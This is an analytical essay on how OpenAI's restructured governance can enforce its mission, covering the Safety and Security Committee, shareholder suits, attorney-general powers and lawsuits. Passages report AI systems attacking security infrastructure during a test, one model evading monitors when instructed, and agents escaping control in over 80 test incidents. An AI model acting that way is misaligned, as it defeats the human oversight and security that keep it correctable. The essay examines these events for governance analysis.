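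The Preparedness Framework offered little guidance for this decision. OpenAI had not updated it since April 2025, although the framework calls for a review at least once a year. It doesn't specify safeguards for Critical models, because OpenAI meant to add them before any model reached that level. In August the company said it would revise the framework, but Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had rated Astra as Critical before making the revision. The campaign believes OpenAI was improvising the safeguards.

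In May OpenAI had also published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain considers it weaker than the older one. For example, it lacks the commitment to stop development when a model reaches Critical, and it applies mostly to models that OpenAI releases to outsiders. But the new framework is the one that OpenAI can be penalized for breaking in California. This makes the SSC more important for enforcing the stricter promises in the older framework.

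The evidence on Astra was mixed. OpenAI built a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model could attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when researchers told it to try. Better monitoring was one of the main reforms after July.

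A committee that cared only about the mission could have approved the release on this evidence or asked for more time. OpenAI does not mention the SSC in the September announcement or the safety overview. The committee probably reviewed Astra, given its approval right and Kolter's account of how reviews work, but OpenAI has not said what the committee concluded.

Later that month, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The delay is a good sign about the company's management, but it is not evidence about the SSC, because OpenAI presented it as its own decision and cautious management gives the committee less reason to use its veto.

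### Whether the committee has the means

The SSC's members are part-time directors. As of early September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, for grantmaking and general operations, and it still had no chief executive. EyesOnOpenAI wrote in October that the committee "technically exists on paper". EyesOnOpenAI's doubts about part-time directors come from Not For Private Gain, so they are not independent evidence. Christiano's appointment on 9 September added expertise to the Foundation's board, but a part-time director cannot replace staff.

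OpenAI's account and the critics' are compatible. The SSC can probably delay a model the company brings to it for review, as Kolter testified. There is much less reason to think it can discover dangers the company has missed or not reported, and the Hugging Face incident began with dangers of that kind.

Part-time audit committees at large companies can oversee complicated work with the help of outside auditors who report to them. The SSC has no publicly known equivalent. The security firm CrowdStrike and the research groups METR and Redwood Research examined the July incident, but by arrangement with the company.

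The Foundation already has the right to fix this. Under the memorandum, the company must provide, free of charge, the staff, research access and other resources that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on this point, but the Foundation may not have asked for enough. Its board would have to make the request, and most of the board's members also run the company that would have to pay.

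Borrowed employees would still depend on the company for their careers, so it would be better for the Foundation to hire its own staff. In March the Foundation announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Twenty specialists at $1 million each would cost 2% of that.

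## Who can enforce the mission

If the Foundation's directors don't use their powers, someone else would have to either compel them to act or challenge the company directly. Members of the public generally cannot do either, although the mission exists for their benefit. Large shareholders can sue the company's directors, and attorneys general can sue the Foundation.

### What shareholders can do

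The main rules for PBCs are in sections 362 to 367 of title 8 of the Delaware Code. Section 365 requires directors to balance the three interests a PBC serves, without ranking them. Directors meet this duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This standard is easy to meet. For example, a director who read a staff paper on a lobbying campaign, had no personal stake in the campaign and voted for it to protect revenue would almost certainly meet it.

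Under the same section, a member of the public's interest in the stated benefit does not give the directors a duty to that person. In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI wrote that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", but nobody can sue the company's directors on humanity's behalf.

Under section 367, only shareholders who hold at least 2% of the shares, alone or together, can sue to enforce the board's balancing duty. At a valuation of $852 billion, that is about $17 billion of stock. The Foundation and Microsoft each hold enough, and a few other large investors may too. But investors mostly bought their shares to make money, and the Foundation would be suing a board made up of its own directors.

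Directors might owe no damages even if a suit succeeds. Delaware allows a company's certificate of incorporation to exempt them from damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Unless the certificate provides otherwise, a director's failure to balance interests as the law requires isn't treated as disloyalty or bad faith if the director has no conflict of interest. A court could still order the company to change its conduct.

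No court appears to have held a PBC's directors liable for neglecting the stated benefit. In August, Latsonas (2026) wrote in *The Punctilio of Humanity* that Delaware's courts had not yet defined how directors must strike the required balance. Greg Curtis, who runs the nonprofit shareholder of the clothing company Patagonia, told Latsonas that the PBC form can slip into "greenwashing completely", partly because boards have so much discretion over how they report their progress. Curtis has no obvious reason to criticize the form, since Patagonia is one of the best-known successes among PBCs.

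### The stricter rule on safety and security

On safety and security issues, OpenAI's certificate replaces the balancing duty with a mission-only rule. Section 141(a) of the Delaware code permits this by allowing a corporation to modify how its board manages the business. A board that delayed a safeguard to protect revenue would violate the certificate, even if an ordinary PBC's board could lawfully do the same.

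Such a violation would be hard to prove, because directors can describe most commercial choices as serving the mission. Releasing a model early brings in money, but a director may also sincerely believe that it gives people a useful tool and keeps OpenAI ahead of less careful rivals. A court would have to work out which reason led to the release.

It is also unclear which shareholders could sue. The 2% threshold applies to suits that enforce the balancing requirement. A smaller shareholder could argue that the mission-only rule is a different requirement, so the threshold doesn't apply, but no court has ruled on this. The Foundation could sue too, or just replace the directors. California's attorney general could sue under the memorandum, which records OpenAI's commitment to have the rule.

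Ordinary balancing still applies to lobbying, and probably to prices, advertising and fundraising. The company could strictly follow the mission-only rule for its own models while campaigning against laws that would require the same caution from the whole industry.

### The missing word and the Charter's pledge

Critics also object that OpenAI removed "safely" from its mission statement. The nonprofit's tax filing for 2023 gave the mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The next filing, from 2025, has only the current wording, that AGI should benefit all of humanity. Fortune counted six changes of wording in nine filings. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, points out that the tax authority can use the wording to judge whether a nonprofit still deserves its tax exemption. The *OpenAI Report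 Card* describes the deletion as part of the restructuring and counts it against OpenAI on safety.

This is weaker evidence than the critics suggest. The Charter has used similar short wording since 2018, and the California Attorney General's memorandum takes the mission from the nonprofit's certificate, not its tax return. The mission-only rule also covers safety explicitly, which gives a court more to apply than the word "safely" alone. Removing "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" may matter more, since that phrase indicated what should happen when the mission and profit conflict.

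The Charter makes a more demanding promise that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. The agreements require the company to publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission, and a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called this one of the key concessions. But the pledge is not in the company's certificate, and Not For Private Gain says it would have to be there to bind the company legally.

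The pledge could soon matter. The Charter suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years. Not For Private Gain reports that Altman said in 2026 he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he is right, a close rival may well meet that trigger. OpenAI would still judge for itself whether the rival was safety-conscious enough, and it has said little about how it would decide.

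The directors would also have to decide whether stopping is a safety issue. OpenAI made the pledge because it feared that the late stages of AGI development would become a race with no time for adequate precautions, which suggests that stopping is a safety issue. In that case, the directors could not take the enormous loss to shareholders into account. If they treated the decision as commercial strategy, they could weigh that loss against the mission, and it is hard to imagine them stopping.

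### What the attorneys general can do

Attorneys general supervise charities, so they can influence the company through the Foundation, whose directors must use their powers over the company to serve the mission. An attorney general can in principle sue the Foundation's directors if they keep a company director who undermines the mission, or if the SSC allows a dangerous release for commercial reasons.

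But an attorney general would have to prove that the Foundation's directors breached their own duties, not just that the company did something harmful. Courts usually defer to directors who informed themselves and acted in good faith, though conflicts of interest can weaken that defence.

The restructuring agreements add several tools:

| Tool | What the attorney general gets | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
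| Meetings | Access to senior company staff every quarter and to members of a Foundation board committee twice a year | The public learns nothing about the meetings |
| Annual public report | The company's account of its progress towards the mission | No prescribed contents or outside audit |
| 21 days' notice | Time to examine major changes to the company's control or mission, with experts at the Foundation's expense | No veto |
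| Court action | A forum for disputes, the San Francisco Superior Court under the California memorandum | No fixed penalties |

In California, the 21-day notice period doesn't begin until the attorney general has all the material facts, which makes it more useful than it looks. OpenAI can't cancel the memorandum on its own, because termination requires written consent from both sides.

The Foundation's control could end even while the memorandum remains in force, because the memorandum allows the Foundation to give up its Class N stock. Giving up the stock would presumably count as a change of control and require notice, although the memorandum doesn't explicitly list it.

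An attorney general could then argue that control of OpenAI is a charitable asset and that directors who gave it up breached their duty. That argument would be strong if the Foundation got nothing in return, but harder to make if the Foundation sold control for a very high price and spent the money on curing diseases.

The first annual report was due by about the end of October 2026. Delaware law requires only a statement to shareholders every two years, so annual reporting was a real concession. The Not For Private Gain campaign found no report as of early September, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has published one since. The campaign had asked for the report to explain how the SSC has used its powers, how dual directors manage their two duties, and what OpenAI has done to prepare for the Charter's pledge.

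### Musk's lawsuit

Donors and beneficiaries generally can't sue to make a charity follow its purpose, as Latsonas explains. Musk, who had donated tens of millions of dollars to OpenAI, sued anyway, arguing that its leaders had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by turning the nonprofit's work into a business. In May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted that finding.

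The verdict therefore leaves open whether OpenAI breached a charitable trust, and it doesn't test the October 2025 structure. The case still shows why private lawsuits are an unreliable way to protect the mission. Musk runs a competing AI company, which gave him a motive of his own, and he lost because of when he sued.

The trial did reveal most of what the public knows about how the SSC has used its powers, including through Kolter's testimony about delayed models. It also renewed pressure on Bonta. During the trial, EyesOnOpenAI (2026) asked him to revisit his agreement with OpenAI, citing new evidence of possible governance failures.

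### California's lawsuit

When Bonta accepted the restructuring, he said his office had secured concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). On 16 November 2026, he sued both the Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges a culture at OpenAI that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

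His office had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI in reply to a public records request from Aguilar and Bracy's coalition, the two reported in July. It announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September. OpenAI then told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

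Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from the old ones. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If 80 incidents each counted as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of customers OpenAI misled, but an order to change how OpenAI tests models would probably matter more than the penalties.

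OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Pusateri also pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

If Bonta's allegations are correct, the company may well have violated the mission-only rule. But he sued under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to businesses whether or not a charity controls them. Other states can also investigate OpenAI without supervising the Foundation. In June a coalition of 42 attorneys general was already investigating it over user safety, data practices and child protection (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*).

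The suit is good evidence that Bonta is willing to take OpenAI to court, but it offers little evidence about whether charity law can make the Foundation use its powers. Perhaps he chose the other laws because they don't require him to show what the Foundation's directors knew. Suing the Foundation is still useful because a court order could bind the body that appoints the company's board.

Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with publicly available material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. If that is true, OpenAI's voluntary answers at the regular quarterly meetings probably didn't provide much more information.

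### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 and now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Once a PBC is listed, the stake that stockholders need to sue over the balancing duty falls to 2% of the shares or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. The 50 or so member groups of EyesOnOpenAI could together meet the $2 million threshold by holding about $40,000 of stock each.

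They would still have to satisfy the other rules for shareholder suits, such as having owned shares at the time of the decision they are challenging, and courts would judge the directors by the same lenient standard. Investors who think the board has sacrificed too much profit could sue just as easily, and there would probably be more of them. On safety and security, though, the mission-only rule would give the directors a strong defence.

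A listing would also give shareholders rights under securities law. They could sue over misleading statements about the company's governance without owning 2% of it, and OpenAI would have to explain its governance risks to investors before selling them shares. EyesOnOpenAI wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, to make sure that OpenAI discloses these risks fully.

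Aguilar and Bracy argue that many investors will be surprised to learn that the company's board is controlled by a charity that must legally put its mission before the share price. They add that the certificate doesn't define "safety and security". They want the SEC to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI discloses these risks. They also worry about proposed rules that would require less disclosure from the most highly valued companies.

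The SEC's job is to protect investors, so it has little reason to object if the Foundation is too weak. Disclosure could still help the mission by revealing the SSC's contract or what "safety and security" means. But if investors learn exactly how a charity can delay the company's products, they may pay less for the shares, which would give the company a reason to seek weaker terms. OpenAI already needs to win investors over. EconoTimes reports that the company cut its latest fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion, and its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, after demand fell short.

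### Goldblatt's objection

The most developed legal criticism is *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, in which Goldblatt, of the University of California, Los Angeles, argues that OpenAI's structure creates real friction but "fires on the wrong triggers". Delaware designed the PBC for businesses that add a public purpose to the pursuit of profit, but OpenAI started with a public purpose and used the form to make the pursuit of profit legitimate.

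Goldblatt argues that three parts of the law fail to work as intended as a result. The freedom to balance interests, meant to protect directors who gave up some profit for a good cause, protects OpenAI's directors when they give up some of the mission for profit. The exemption from damages covers the decisions that most need oversight. And because the mission is so broad and profit is now a legitimate aim, a court has no benchmark for judging whether the directors struck the right balance.

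This argument is convincing for decisions such as lobbying. It is less convincing for safety and security decisions, where the certificate does not let directors balance competing interests or treat profit as a legitimate aim. The mission is still vague there, but a court could at least ask whether directors considered a factor that the certificate rules out.

Goldblatt also names dangers that no version of the PBC rules would address: commercial pressure that never triggers a formal checkpoint, government coercion, and executives who act on their own. The Hugging Face incident supports the point about checkpoints because the attack came from a test, not a release.

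Goldblatt compares how OpenAI and Anthropic responded to coercion by the US Department of Defense in February 2026. OpenAI did not visibly resist the government's demands. Anthropic did, at great commercial risk, even though it had fewer structural protections for its mission. Goldblatt credits this resistance to the conviction of Anthropic's leaders. One episode can't show that structure is unimportant, partly because a company's structure affects which leaders it keeps.

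The episode also counts against the broader claim in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all ultimately resolve such tensions in favour of financial interest. If Goldblatt's account is right, at least one of them risked a great deal of money for a principle.

Aprill's view that the settlement improves on the earlier proposals is compatible with Goldblatt's. Not For Private Gain argued that under the December 2024 plan, only shareholders would have had recourse if the company had grossly disregarded the mission. Now the attorneys general have an agreement they can enforce. The Foundation also has real powers, and the attorneys general can sue its directors for failing to use them. This is a clear improvement, even if those powers don't cover some of the most serious dangers.

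Goldblatt defends the structure by arguing that it can make failures visible and costly and let outsiders respond to them. So far, the structure has done little to make failures visible. The public learned of the Hugging Face attack from its victim, and of the SSC's delays from Musk's lawsuit.

The outside response has been stronger. Jennings said in 2025 that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom", and Bonta has since filed suit. But his suit doesn't depend on the Foundation's control of the company, and no attorney general is known to have sued the Foundation's directors for failing to use that control.
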